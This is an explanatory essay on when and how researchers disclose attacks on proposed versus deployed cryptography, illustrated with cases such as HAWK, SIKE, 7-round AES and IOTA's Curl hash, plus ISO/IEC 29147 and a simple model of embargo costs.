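# Disclosing attacks on deployed and on merely proposed cryptography

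## Two customs for publishing an attack

Cryptographers who break a scheme that has only been proposed usually post the attack publicly within days, most often on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a website for papers that have not yet passed peer review. If the attack is on a cryptographic library already in use, they usually tell its maintainers privately first and publish after the library is fixed.

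The proposed scheme is a *candidate scheme*, a design that its authors have submitted for review, for instance to a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that no standards body has adopted. The library is *deployed cryptography*, which covers any algorithm, protocol, library or device that people rely on now to protect data, money or access. The mathematics of the two attacks may look much the same, but the attacks differ in who could get hurt if a stranger read the paper tomorrow.

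### What counts as a break

Designers state the strength of a scheme in bits. If a scheme has *n* bits of security, the best known attack on it takes about 2^n basic operations, so every extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A simple cipher is measured against brute force, which means trying keys until one fits. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far more than any existing computer could try.

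Academic cryptographers set a low bar for calling a scheme "broken". Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, counts as a break any weakness that an attacker could exploit with less work than brute force, even if the attack is impractical. An attack that needs 2^110 encryptions therefore breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key, although nobody could run it. Public-key schemes have more mathematical structure, and the best attacks on them often need much less work than guessing keys, so it is more natural to compare an attack with the security level the designers claimed. In general, a *break* is an attack that defeats a scheme with clearly less work than its designers claimed it would take, whether or not anyone could run it.

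SNOVA is a candidate scheme for digital signatures, in which the holder of a secret key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For one choice of SNOVA's parameters, Le, Bros and colleagues (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, estimated the work their attack requires at about 181 bits, down from 310 for the best earlier attack. The attack is still infeasible, even though the work fell by a factor of 2^129. But a drop of that size means that people had misjudged how well the scheme resists attack, and it is hard to be confident that the next estimate won't be lower again.

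Other breaks run on ordinary hardware. Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced an attack on the candidate EHTv3 that collects 500,000 signatures and produces a private key equivalent to the real one. The computation takes about 122 core-hours, or roughly five days on a single processor core. An attack that yields the secret key or an equivalent is called *key recovery*, and it lets the attacker sign anything in the owner's name.

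The same attack can be practical against a small version of a scheme and only theoretical against a larger one. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview found a key-recovery attack on HAWK, another candidate signature scheme, that cut the work needed to break the small version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38. In the technical paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) report recovering a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. They estimate that the attack cuts the work for HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, which is a serious loss of security but still leaves the attack impractical.

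### From paper to product

A design starts as a paper, and its authors may then enter it in a public call. In December 2016, NIST issued its first call for post-quantum schemes, which should withstand quantum computers. Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography* reports that NIST received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as candidates. Several rounds of public scrutiny followed. NIST announced its first selections in July 2022. In 2023 it released three draft standards, each derived from a submission, and opened a further comment period.

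NIST is still running a separate competition for signature schemes. It issued the call for submissions in 2022, and its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named the nine remaining candidates on 14 May 2026, including HAWK and SNOVA. Their designers may submit updated specifications, so a candidate can change between rounds.

NIST adopted AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in 2001 after a competition. Once a standard exists, programmers write the algorithm into libraries, and vendors build those libraries into browsers, phones and payment systems. Programmers can introduce new mistakes at this stage. Anthropic had earlier used the same model to find vulnerabilities in major cryptographic libraries, all caused by errors in implementing sound algorithms, which a patch can fix. The HAWK attack exploits the mathematics of the design, so careful programming would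 not have prevented it.

Researchers publish attacks on candidates mainly in two places. The first is the *ePrint* archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose forerunner Oded Goldreich started in 1996. According to IACR's *Cryptology ePrint Archive*, any author can submit, and an editor checks that the paper concerns cryptology. Nobody referees it for quality or correctness, so a newly posted attack is best read as a claim that others have yet to check. Authors can revise or remove a paper at any time, but the archive permanently keeps the title and abstract of a removed paper, so an author cannot erase the announcement of a break that turns out to be wrong.

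The second place is *pqc-forum*, NIST's public mailing list for comments on candidate post-quantum schemes. A researcher can file an "official comment" on a candidate. According to NIST's *Round 4 Submissions*, the agency posts all relevant comments in full and forwards subscribers' comments to the list. The designers, their rivals and NIST's staff therefore read the attack at about the same time, and the designers can answer in the same thread.

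### Why researchers attack candidates in the open

Nobody has proved outright that any practical public-key scheme is secure. The usual proof shows that breaking the scheme would mean solving some mathematical problem, which is believed to be hard because capable people have tried and failed to solve it. HAWK's security depends on the problem of recognising when two lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are the same apart from a rotation or reflection. The security level of such a scheme, given in bits, is an estimate of how much work the best known attack would take.

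The quality of that report depends on the attacks that people publish. If a researcher broke a candidate and kept quiet, NIST would go on comparing it with its rivals using false figures, and outsiders would take the lack of published attacks as a sign of strength. Secrecy would also protect nobody, because the scheme would not yet be securing any messages or bank accounts. The danger would come later, if the scheme became a standard and someone less scrupulous found the same flaw.

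Designers of proposed schemes ask for attacks. In *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*, posted to a public list, Feussner and Semaev invited cryptanalysts to examine their scheme DEFIv2 and supplied a deliberately weak 90-bit version for them to try to break. On 4 May 2026 a reader replied on the list that he believed he had found an attack. Attacks can also be published to argue against using a scheme at all. *Breaking the KAZ Suite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented key-recovery attacks on candidates in a Malaysian selection process and concluded that the schemes were unfit for any deployment.

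Open review can also move very fast. China began the public review of its own new candidates, in its NGCC programme, in September 2026, and *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in three days. That total needs some care because it includes bugs in the submitted code that an AI-assisted sweep found on the first day. The more informative figure is the five designs that other researchers broke on the second day.

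People can also learn from a published attack about schemes other than its target. Straznickas and Weis stated that their construction does not carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme, and described the algebraic settings in which the construction fails. Other cryptographers can check both statements because the method is published. If the two had announced only that HAWK was weak, designers of other lattice schemes would have had to guess whether their own schemes were affected.

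Surviving review is evidence that a scheme is secure, but not proof. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years before Anthropic's model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, late in the process. HAWK's developers withdrew it after the disclosure, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. The withdrawal was a hard loss for the people who had worked on HAWK, but it didn't require users to change their passwords.

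### Why attacks on deployed cryptography go to the maintainers first

When an attack on a deployed system becomes public, users remain exposed until they install a fix. Maintainers first have to reproduce the flaw, write and test the fix, and distribute it. In the meantime, anyone who reads the attack can try it, and most users can do little except stop using the product.

Albrecht and Paterson are academics who have spent decades attacking deployed systems. Their retrospective, *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild*, calls *coordinated disclosure* the standard approach: researchers first tell those who can repair the flaw, then publish after a repair or an agreed date. This shortens the time between publication and repair. The *embargo* is the period in which those who know about the flaw agree not to publish. Albrecht was part of a team that examined Telegram's protocol because protesters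 in Hong Kong were organising through its large group chats. The team reported several vulnerabilities, and Telegram fixed them. Publishing the attacks first would have made them available to anyone who wanted to use them against those protesters.

An embargo can fail even if no one publishes a paper. Albrecht and Paterson complain that some vendors start patching in a public code repository as soon as they hear of a flaw. A competent attacker can then compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw before the repaired version reaches users.

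In their view, a researcher's underlying duty is to the people who depend on the system, because a researcher usually has no legal or commercial tie to the vendor. Cooperating with a vendor is therefore a means of protecting users, and a researcher may have reason to stop cooperating when that no longer protects them.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Computer security reached this arrangement after a long argument, which Babbush and Neven (2026) summarise in a paragraph of *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They work at Google and had a stake in how the argument was presented, because they were defending their own decision to withhold the details of a quantum attack, but they outline the positions fairly.

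People who favour secrecy argue that publishing a vulnerability shows criminals how to exploit it. This argument is strongest when no fix exists or users are slow to install one, because publication then helps attackers immediately and defenders only later, if at all.

*Full disclosure* means publishing every detail of a flaw at once, without waiting for a repair. Its supporters argue that people can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of, and that vendors fix flaws faster when their customers know. The case of Bridgefy, a messaging app used by protesters according to press reports, shows why this position still has support. Albrecht and Paterson recount that researchers broke its protocol with practical attacks, the company fixed it, and researchers broke it again, all within two years. They suggest that warning users away from such a product may protect them better than another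 patch from an inexperienced team. But they add that many people can't choose which product they use, and for that reason they lean back towards working with vendors.

Who is right in this dispute depends mostly on two facts: whether attackers would find the flaw without help, and whether the vendor would repair it without pressure. Silence does little harm if attackers wouldn't and the vendor would, but if the vendor delays while attackers get close to finding the flaw, it leaves users exposed to people who know more than they do. The researcher seldom knows either fact at the start. Coordinated disclosure, once called "responsible disclosure", therefore gives the vendor a head start but keeps the threat of publication, typically through a fixed deadline.

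The settlement is recorded in an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), sets out how vendors should receive reports of vulnerabilities and publish repairs, and has a separate clause on the embargo. Its aims are to reduce users' risk, give them enough information to judge that risk themselves, and limit the harm that disclosure itself can do.

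Babbush and Neven slightly overstate the case when they write that variants of responsible disclosure "with strict deadlines" have become this standard. The standard sets the order of events but not the length of the wait. It makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy, and its introduction rules out a single fixed process for every case.

The ISO/IEC standard also fits the two customs better than one might expect. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a "system, product, component, or service". A candidate that exists only as a specification and some test code is hardly any of these, so publishing an attack on it immediately need not violate the standard.

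### Who can enforce the customs

Hardly anyone can directly require a researcher to follow either custom. ISO/IEC 29147 applies to vendors "who choose to practice" disclosure and places no requirements on the researcher who found the flaw. A revision, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, has been under way since October 2025. Its draft scope covers anyone who practises disclosure, but still addresses the requirements to vendors. IACR (2014) encouraged authors to put their submissions on ePrint "as soon as practically possible", but an author who waits breaks no rule.

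Some bodies have a little power over part of the process. NIST decides which candidates advance, so designers who ignore a published break risk elimination. An ePrint editor can reject a paper, but the check that IACR describes concerns the paper's subject and would not catch an author who had failed to warn a vendor. Contracts restrict researchers more than these bodies do. Many companies now receive reports through bug-bounty services, which pay for vulnerabilities and often require the finder to agree to some form of non-disclosure in return. Albrecht and Paterson advise researchers to avoid such intermediaries and keep full control over when they publish.

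The same two authors found that public criticism had little lasting effect on vendors and did not make their products less popular. A researcher's real leverage over a slow vendor is the ability to publish anyway. Except for whatever local law allows, the vendor has no comparable leverage over a researcher who has signed no agreement.

This leaves a lot to individual judgement, even for a candidate. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, shared advance copies of its research with the US government and industry partners, and notified the public NIST list only when it released its results on 28 July. Anthropic chose to wait those several weeks, although the custom for candidates did not require it. The paper reached ePrint on 3 August.

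## Deciding whether anyone depends on the scheme

The two customs sort attacks by whether people rely on the target, and the target's official status doesn't always settle that. A candidate may already be running inside somebody's product, and an attack on a worldwide standard may work only on a weakened version that nobody uses. Before choosing a custom, the finder can ask five questions:

1. Who runs the scheme now?
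2. Can anyone carry out the attack today?
3. Can the people affected repair the flaw?
4. How likely are others to know the attack already, or to find it soon?
5. Who pays for a delay in publishing?

### Answering the five questions

Nobody keeps a register of who has copied a piece of research code, so finding its users can take some searching. In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies*, Böhme, Eckey and colleagues describe the case of libzerocoin, a prototype library that the inventors of a protocol for untraceable payments wrote to validate their research. The code carried a prominent warning that it was there for people to examine, test and probably break, but a cryptocurrency called Zcoin used it unchanged. Researchers who had reported three vulnerabilities to Zcoin discovered months later that more than 1,600 public code repositories contained exact copies of the library.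 They could not warn that many strangers confidentially, so they narrowed the list to fewer than ten real currencies, and trusted four of those enough to tell them.

Whether anyone can carry out an attack depends on the resources it requires and which version of the scheme it works against. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which found the HAWK attack, also found an attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that forms part of an international standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack recovers a key in under an hour on a modern desktop computer. But it works on a version with 13 rounds of scrambling, and the real cipher has 24, so the attack doesn't threaten any device.

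Böhme and colleagues explain that cryptocurrencies are harder to repair than ordinary software because a change to the rules for valid payments works only if a large majority of the network adopts it. Some programs that hold money on a blockchain are unchangeable by design. In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, disabled a library that 584 such wallets relied on, and $152 million became permanently inaccessible.

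The finder can only guess what others know, though the attack itself gives some clues. If it combines familiar tools, other people can combine them too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing in Cryptography Engineering (2026), found the HAWK attack worrying because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known techniques. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, using the model GPT-5.6. Other candidates are open to the same kind of search. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the developers of a new benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, who say AI models found a key-recovery attack on one design and an error in another's security proof. As far as the developers could tell, neither was previously known.

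A discovery can also stay private for a long time. Researchers at IBM found a version of differential cryptanalysis, now a standard way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and chose not to publish it. Biham and Shamir published the technique 17 years later, in 1991. A discovery today would probably stay private for much less time, because models can now search for attacks cheaply.

Private warnings can increase the number of people who know about a flaw. After the developers of the currency Monero repaired a flaw in their own network, they privately warned the developers of other currencies that shared the design. Immediately afterwards, somebody used the flaw to create 693 million coins on one of them, Bytecoin. Böhme and colleagues could not establish who did it, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the warning leaked. Still, a finder who has many people to notify should take the risk of a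 leak into account.

Delaying disclosure harms people who would have acted differently if they had known about the attack. When the scheme is only a candidate, these are mostly reviewers and rival designers who keep working from false figures. If it is already in a product, they include customers who would have stopped using it or never started. The developers of the currency Zcash found a flaw in March 2018 that would have let an attacker create coins undetectably, and disclosed it publicly in February 2019. People who bought the currency in between did not know that its supply might have been inflated. It remains unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw.

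### A simple model of waiting

The answers can be combined in a small model. It is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature on disclosure. Suppose that the finder must choose between publishing today and publishing after an embargo, by which time a repair will be ready. Let:

- p be the chance that attackers use the attack once it is public
- h be the harm for each day on which they use it
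- F be the number of days that users stay exposed after publication if no repair is ready
- L be the number of days that they stay exposed if a repair is ready
- E be the length of the embargo in days
- q be the chance that somebody else finds the attack during the embargo and uses it
- d be the cost of each day of delay to everyone who would benefit from knowing

Publishing today causes an expected harm of p·h·F. Publishing once a repair is ready causes an expected harm of p·h·L, which is smaller but not zero because some people install updates late. Waiting for the repair therefore reduces the expected harm by p·h·(F − L).

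There are two costs to set against that saving. If somebody else finds the attack, and is equally likely to do so at any time in the embargo, then on average half the embargo is still to run. That gives an expected harm of q·h·E/2. The delay itself costs d·E. Waiting is better when:

p·h·(F − L) > q·h·E/2 + d·E

Suppose that p is 0.5, h is 100 units of harm a day, F is 60 days, L is 20 days and E is 90 days. Waiting prevents 0.5 × 100 × 40, or 2,000 units of harm. If q is 0.05, rediscovery adds back 0.05 × 100 × 45, or 225 units. The net reduction is 1,775 units over 90 days of delay, so waiting is better as long as d is below about 19.7 units a day.

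If q is 0.6, the harm from rediscovery is 2,700 units, and publishing is better even if delay does no harm. With these numbers, publishing becomes the better choice at a q of about 0.44 when d is zero, and at a lower q when d is positive. If nobody uses the scheme, as is usual for a candidate, h is zero, so the saving and the harm from rediscovery are also zero, and any positive d favours publishing at once.

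The model treats q as fixed, but a longer embargo gives other people more time to find the attack. If the daily chance of rediscovery is small and steady, doubling the embargo roughly doubles both q and the average time the other finder has to use the attack, so the expected harm from rediscovery roughly quadruples. The probabilities p and q are also likely to be positively correlated, since an attack that is easy to use after publication is often easy to find beforehand.

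Harm can happen all at once instead of building up day by day. A thief can empty an account in minutes, and an eavesdropper who has recorded years of messages can read them in one sitting. Adding all the harm into one total also hides who bears it. It is hard to compare a day's delay that slightly inconveniences many researchers with an arrest that follows from one decrypted message.

The model's largest omission is probably the vendor's behaviour. It assumes that a repair will be ready on the last day of the embargo, but the repair may come late or leak early. It also leaves out the options of publishing a warning without the method and of never publishing. If no repair is possible, F equals L and the formula favours publishing at once, even though publication may help only the attackers. The formula should not be used for cases such as quantum attacks on the elliptic curves that protect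 cryptocurrencies, where users would have to move to a different algorithm.

A finder will rarely know any of these quantities well, but working through the formula shows which of them would change the decision and are therefore worth a few more days of investigation.

### xx messenger: a candidate inside a live product

The attack that ended SIKE's chances of standardization appeared on ePrint on Saturday, 30 July 2022. It broke SIDH, the method SIKE was built on, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. SIKE was still a candidate, so posting the attack openly followed the custom for proposed schemes. But xx messenger, a privacy-focused chat app, already used SIDH to set up keys between its users.

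The company behind the app responded the same day. xx network's *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx* (2022) congratulated and thanked the researchers, but added, "we wish you had not posted this attack on a Saturday morning". It told users their messages were safe and said the team would replace the broken part as soon as possible.

The messages were safe because the developers had paired SIDH with 3072-bit Diffie-Hellman, a much older key exchange, and an eavesdropper had to break both. Diffie-Hellman at that size resists every known attack that does not need a large quantum computer. Users did lose protection that Saturday against somebody who records their messages now and decrypts them years later, once such a computer exists.

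An earlier private warning would have done little to restore that protection. It could not have protected messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded, and it could have helped with new ones only if xx network had a replacement ready, which it did not. Its developers first leaned towards CSIDH, a related scheme. A reader on the company's forum then replied that, according to a 2019 analysis, CSIDH's proposed parameters fell well short of their claimed security against quantum computers. The developers answered that this was a problem of choosing parameters and that they would review the research before deciding.

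They were reluctant to take one of the better-known alternatives because the larger keys would not fit in a single packet, and a second packet could add several seconds of delay on their network. They later moved to CTIDH, which is from the same family as CSIDH. So even a cooperative vendor with full control of its software would not have solved this design problem with a weekend's notice.

In the model's terms, h was close to zero for the time being, and reviewers were still considering SIKE as a possible standard, so each day of silence did real harm and open publication was the better choice. The complaint about publishing on a Saturday still has some merit. Waiting until Monday would have delayed the news to reviewers by two days, but it would have given the engineers of any affected product a working week to respond.

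The answer would have been different if xx messenger had relied on SIDH alone. Anyone with a laptop could then have attacked its key exchange, and the company would have had a strong claim to advance notice. But the researchers would still have needed to know that the product existed. A company that builds a candidate scheme into a live product can improve its chances of being warned by telling the scheme's designers, who are likely to hear early about an attack. In its post, Anthropic reasons that HAWK "is only a candidate signature scheme and so is not deployed", and Green agrees that it was not deployed. But SIDH was also a candidate, and xx messenger used it, so whether a candidate is deployed has to be checked separately.

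### Seven rounds of AES: a deployed cipher out of the attack's reach

AES, by contrast, protects traffic almost everywhere. On 28 July 2026, the same day as its HAWK result, Anthropic published an attack on AES in full, although a headline about such an attack sounds like a clear case for private disclosure.

AES encrypts a block of data by repeating the same scrambling step, for 10 rounds when the key is 128 bits long. The new attack works on a version with seven rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack such reduced versions because the results help them judge how much security margin the full cipher has.

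The attack is a type of meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes a large table of intermediate values in advance, then works on captured encryptions until an intermediate value matches an entry in the table, which reveals information about the key. In earlier versions, the attacker had to try all 256 possible values of one key byte at a late stage and look up each one. The model devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same whatever that byte is, so the attacker can skip this guessing. Computing the fingerprint takes more work, which offsets part of the gain, but other improvements recovered some of that loss. Anthropic puts the overall speed-up at between 200 and 800 times, depending on how one measures running time.

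Nobody uses 7-round AES, and the attack on it remains far out of reach. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Anthropic's technical paper, credits the best earlier attack to work from 2013. That attack needed 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and has the victim encrypt under the secret key. Green notes that the new attack still needs 2^105 of them, as well as about 2^89 cipher operations. At a billion blocks a second, the victim would need roughly a million billion years to encrypt the plaintexts.

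Nobody can test an attack of this size from start to finish. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), Anthropic's researchers tested the attack's components and ran the complete attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 planted keys, but only by skipping the two parts that nobody could run at full scale. A machine-checked proof covers the central identity but not the whole attack. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was right.

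This doubt is another reason to publish. Green argues that checking results has become the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real. Outside cryptographers can only check work they can see. Because h is zero and delay does real harm, the case for publishing is very clear, and AES's status as a standard doesn't weaken it.

Other researchers were also working on related problems. Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026) to ePrint on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's release. The date alone doesn't show whether they reached their result independently.

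The situation would be different if the result extended to all 10 rounds with a feasible amount of computation. Anthropic asks how researchers should respond if a model finds an attack that immediately affects real systems, but does not answer the question.

### Curl: a home-made algorithm holding real money

IOTA is a cryptocurrency intended for payments between connected devices. Its developers wrote their own hash function, Curl-P-27, instead of using a standard one. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value, and a cryptographic one should make it infeasible to find a *collision*, two messages with the same value. IOTA users signed the hash of a payment rather than the payment itself, so if two payments had the same hash, a signature on one was also valid for the other.

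Heilman, Narula and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptanalysis of Curl-P and Other Attacks on the IOTA Cryptocurrency*, explain how they produced such pairs. Curl-P-27 keeps an internal state of 729 trits (the base-three digits IOTA uses), scrambles it, and then overwrites the first third with the next piece of the message. The researchers varied two messages that differed in a single trit until, after the scrambling, all the remaining differences lay in that first third. The next piece of the message then overwrote the differences, so both messages ended with the same hash. On 80 processor cores, they could create a pair of colliding payments in under 20 seconds on average.

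A thief would prepare two payments, one harmless and one malicious, persuade the victim to sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the malicious one. The researchers forged signatures on validly formatted payments but sent nothing to the live network.

People were holding money controlled by signatures that used Curl, although no standards body had ever considered it and IOTA had published no formal specification of it. The researchers therefore began a private disclosure on 14 July 2017 rather than treating Curl as an untested proposal. The IOTA developers replaced Curl in the signature scheme on 7 August, and the exchange Bitfinex halted deposits and withdrawals for about three days during the change. The researchers published their report on 7 September, 55 days after first contact.

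IOTA disputed nearly everything in the report except the collisions. IOTA Foundation's *Curl disclosure beyond the headline* (2017), issued the same day, called the findings "valid academic criticisms" of Curl but denied that they were an attack on the currency. It argued that no existing IOTA wallet let a user sign a payment prepared by someone else, so the victim would have to be skilled enough to do so by hand and naive enough to agree. The thief would also need to know the victim's addresses and get the malicious payment confirmed first.

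In a fuller response, the IOTA Foundation (2018) said the developers had made the weakness deliberately, to sabotage fraudulent copies of their software. It said that copies without a central server called the Coordinator would be vulnerable, but that IOTA itself was safe because its Coordinator had to approve every payment and would have stopped the attack.

Ito rejected this explanation in *Our response to "A Cryptocurrency Without a Blockchain"*. He directed the MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers worked. He pointed out that Curl's author, Sergey Ivancheglo, had also said that an AI wrote the function. Ito found neither explanation convincing and thought they contradicted each other. IOTA replied that both were true because Ivancheglo had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a function with that purpose.

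Ivancheglo (2017) published his side of the correspondence, with the researchers' words removed. In a letter of 24 July, six weeks before the report appeared, he wrote that the Coordinator cancelled out the danger of collisions and that the weakness let IOTA attack "scam-driven copycats". The surviving letters therefore give IOTA some support, since he offered this explanation before the bad publicity, though only after the researchers had contacted him.

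The claim that users were never at risk is harder to accept. The Coordinator's source code was secret, so nobody outside could confirm what it would have blocked. Heilman and colleagues said they could not test its effect and knew of no mechanism in it that would have stopped their attack. They also showed that the attack suited payments that need several people's signatures, where one person prepares a payment for another to sign. This weakens the argument that no sensible user would sign somebody else's payment.

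The two sides give similar accounts of the dates but very different accounts of how the researchers behaved. IOTA Foundation's *Official statement regarding the MIT DCI email leaks* (2018) says that the researchers first intended to wait two weeks, then accepted IOTA's proposal to publish on 12 August, and eventually allowed extra time. It complains that they left 20 technical questions unresolved, told journalists and competitors before publication, and released no code to support their claims.

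Each side is partly right about the code. Heilman and colleagues say that the 2017 report came with example collisions and forgeries and with software to check them, but they released the software that generates forgeries later, with their subsequent paper. Böhme and colleagues, who include Narula, one of the discoverers, describe the exchange as tense and say that the discoverers faced threats of lawsuits. IOTA's timeline does record Ivancheglo telling Heilman in October that he would seek legal help to obtain the documentation. The Foundation has since marked all three of its articles as ones it no longer supports.

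The researchers could tell which custom applied without settling this argument. Their attack ran in seconds, real money was at stake, and the developers had enough control over the network to change its signatures within weeks. The researchers could not inspect the one safeguard that might have made the attack harmless. That safeguard would have lowered p in the model, but a finder who has only the vendor's assurance about it can't safely set p to zero.

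If IOTA's explanation was true and its developers had planted the weakness to harm copies of their software, then the users of those copies also needed protection, including any who did not know they were using a fraudulent product. IOTA had no reason to warn them. A finder who believed the explanation would have had to consider contacting the copycat projects separately, at the risk that some of the people running them were the criminals IOTA described.

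## Publishing a break of a proposed scheme

Someone who finds an attack on a scheme that nobody uses can publish it as soon as it is ready, but it is hard to know when that is. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers announced at least five results against post-quantum schemes or their underlying mathematical problems that turned out to be wholly or partly wrong. At least two of these came from specialists who had relied on a false assumption.

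Researchers usually first run the attack on a small version of the scheme, then decide whether to show it to the designers, post the paper and code, announce them on pqc-forum, and deal with the designers' response.

### Testing the attack on a small version

Designers often publish a weakened version of their scheme for other people to attack. HAWK-256 is one example, and nobody proposed it for real use. Running the full attack on such a target, from public key to forged signature, tests every step, including those the attackers took for granted.

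A paper published in May 2026 included no such run. Its author claimed to break four lattice schemes, including HAWK and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that NIST has standardised. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, the former NIST cryptographer Daniel Apon found that the quantity the attack targets in ML-KEM doesn't depend on the secret key. Recovering it therefore doesn't help an attacker. Trying to decrypt one message under a toy key would have exposed the problem.

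A successful test on a small version can also mislead, if that version is weak for reasons that don't apply to the real one. In his talk slides, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reports solving several public challenges for McEliece, an old encryption scheme built on error-correcting codes. He solved TII-252 on a laptop in just over six minutes, but TII-129, which sounds far easier, took four and a half hours on a larger machine. The labels measure the work of a brute-force search, while his attack depends on other features of the parameters and works well only in a special range. He presents the records as no evidence against Classic McEliece, the version that people would actually use. Announcing only that a "252-bit" McEliece key had been broken in six minutes would have caused needless alarm.

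### Showing the designers first

The best reason to notify a candidate's designers privately is that they know their scheme better than anyone and can often tell quickly where an attack fails.

In *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2* (July 2025), Sauerbier Couvée announced that he and two colleagues had developed an attack on RYDE, a candidate signature scheme. The attack relied on a *heuristic*, an unproved assumption that researchers expect to hold, about a system of equations. After contact with the RYDE team, the three concluded that the heuristic needed correcting and that the attack would succeed only with some probability, which they had not yet worked out. They withdrew their estimates of how much computation the attack required and said that RYDE's parameters were still secure. A few days of private correspondence with the RYDE team might have revealed the problem before the announcement.

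Notifying the designers privately has its own risks. They have an interest in finding fault with the attack, and if no publication date is set, they can keep asking questions for months. Another team may publish the same idea in the meantime. The simplest precaution is to give the publication date in the first message and move it only if someone finds a specific error.

### Posting the paper and announcing it

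Readers of a paper that breaks a proposed scheme need to know which parameter sets the attack affects, what resources it and the best earlier attack require, and which steps depend on heuristics. They also need code, because otherwise someone else has to write it before anyone can test the claim.

ePrint doesn't publish papers instantly. It received a paper by Saarinen on 5 July 2026 and approved it the next day, but the HAWK paper by Straznickas and Weis waited from 3 to 6 August. A finder who wants the paper and the announcement to appear together has to submit early or put the paper somewhere else first. Anthropic put its HAWK paper on its own website.

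The SNOVA comment of February 2026 is a good model for the forum post. Le and colleagues named the scheme in the subject line, gave the old and new security estimates for an example parameter set, said how many sets the attack affected, and linked to the full paper. They sent it to both NIST's comment address and the public list. If authors delay posting, a stranger may post their attack first, as happened with SIKE.

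After the announcement, authors should expect to correct the paper in public. A good way to do this is to describe exactly what was wrong in a dated note in the abstract, since many readers will never open the revised PDF.

### SIKE: conceding the same day

In SIDH, the key exchange behind SIKE, each party's secret is a map between two elliptic curves. The exchange also requires each party to publish what its secret map does to certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven found that this extra information lets an attacker test guesses at small pieces of the secret map and so recover it piece by piece.

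The attack code broke all four proposed versions of SIKE on a single processor core, so there was no need to extrapolate from smaller versions. It took 62 minutes on SIKEp434, the smallest, and about 2 hours 19 minutes, 8 hours 15 minutes, and 20 hours 37 minutes on the three larger ones. It also solved two practice challenges set by Microsoft in about 4 and 6 minutes.

Castryck and Decru reportedly told SIKE's designers about their attack eight days before publishing it on 30 July 2022, though cryptographers often treat it as the standard example of an attack posted openly and at once. The pair apparently didn't tell xx messenger, a chat app that was already using SIDH.

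Doge Protocol (2022), who was neither an author of the paper nor a designer of the scheme, was the first to announce the attack on pqc-forum. The post, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, gave the running times and a link to the paper, which Doge Protocol had come across that day. Fourteen minutes later David Jao, one of SIDH's inventors and a member of the SIKE team, replied that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive" and congratulated the authors. He said he had been waiting to let them announce it themselves. His quick confirmation is consistent with the report that he had seen the attack before, though a specialist could also have read the paper that afternoon.

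In the same message, Jao said the designers might be able to block the attack by starting from a random curve. The attack seemed to rely on known facts about the fixed curve from which every SIKE exchange starts, though he warned that it might turn out not to need them. On 10 August another cryptographer, Chris Peikert, told the forum that a two-page paper claimed to break the modified version as well. He couldn't verify the details but found them plausible. By then a second team, Maino and Martindale, had also posted an attack on SIKE.

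The repair lasted eleven days. If Jao had presented it confidently, or if xx network had rushed it into its app, the second break would have done more damage than the first. When an attack uses a new idea, it is usually better to wait for others to explore that idea before proposing new parameters.

### Rainbow: an attack before the selection

The signature scheme Rainbow was a finalist in the same NIST competition. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in about a weekend on a laptop. It isn't clear whether he warned the designers first, so Rainbow can't serve as an example of either practice.

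The timing of the paper mattered more than any notice would have. Beullens published about five months before NIST announced its first selections, and NIST didn't choose Rainbow. If the finder had withheld the attack until the autumn, NIST could have chosen a standard without knowing about it. That August, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti observed in Doge Protocol's thread that NIST's list of signature finalists had already been very short before Rainbow was broken. NIST then planned a new call for signature schemes, mainly to get designs that did not depend on lattices, which led to the competition that HAWK and SNOVA later entered.

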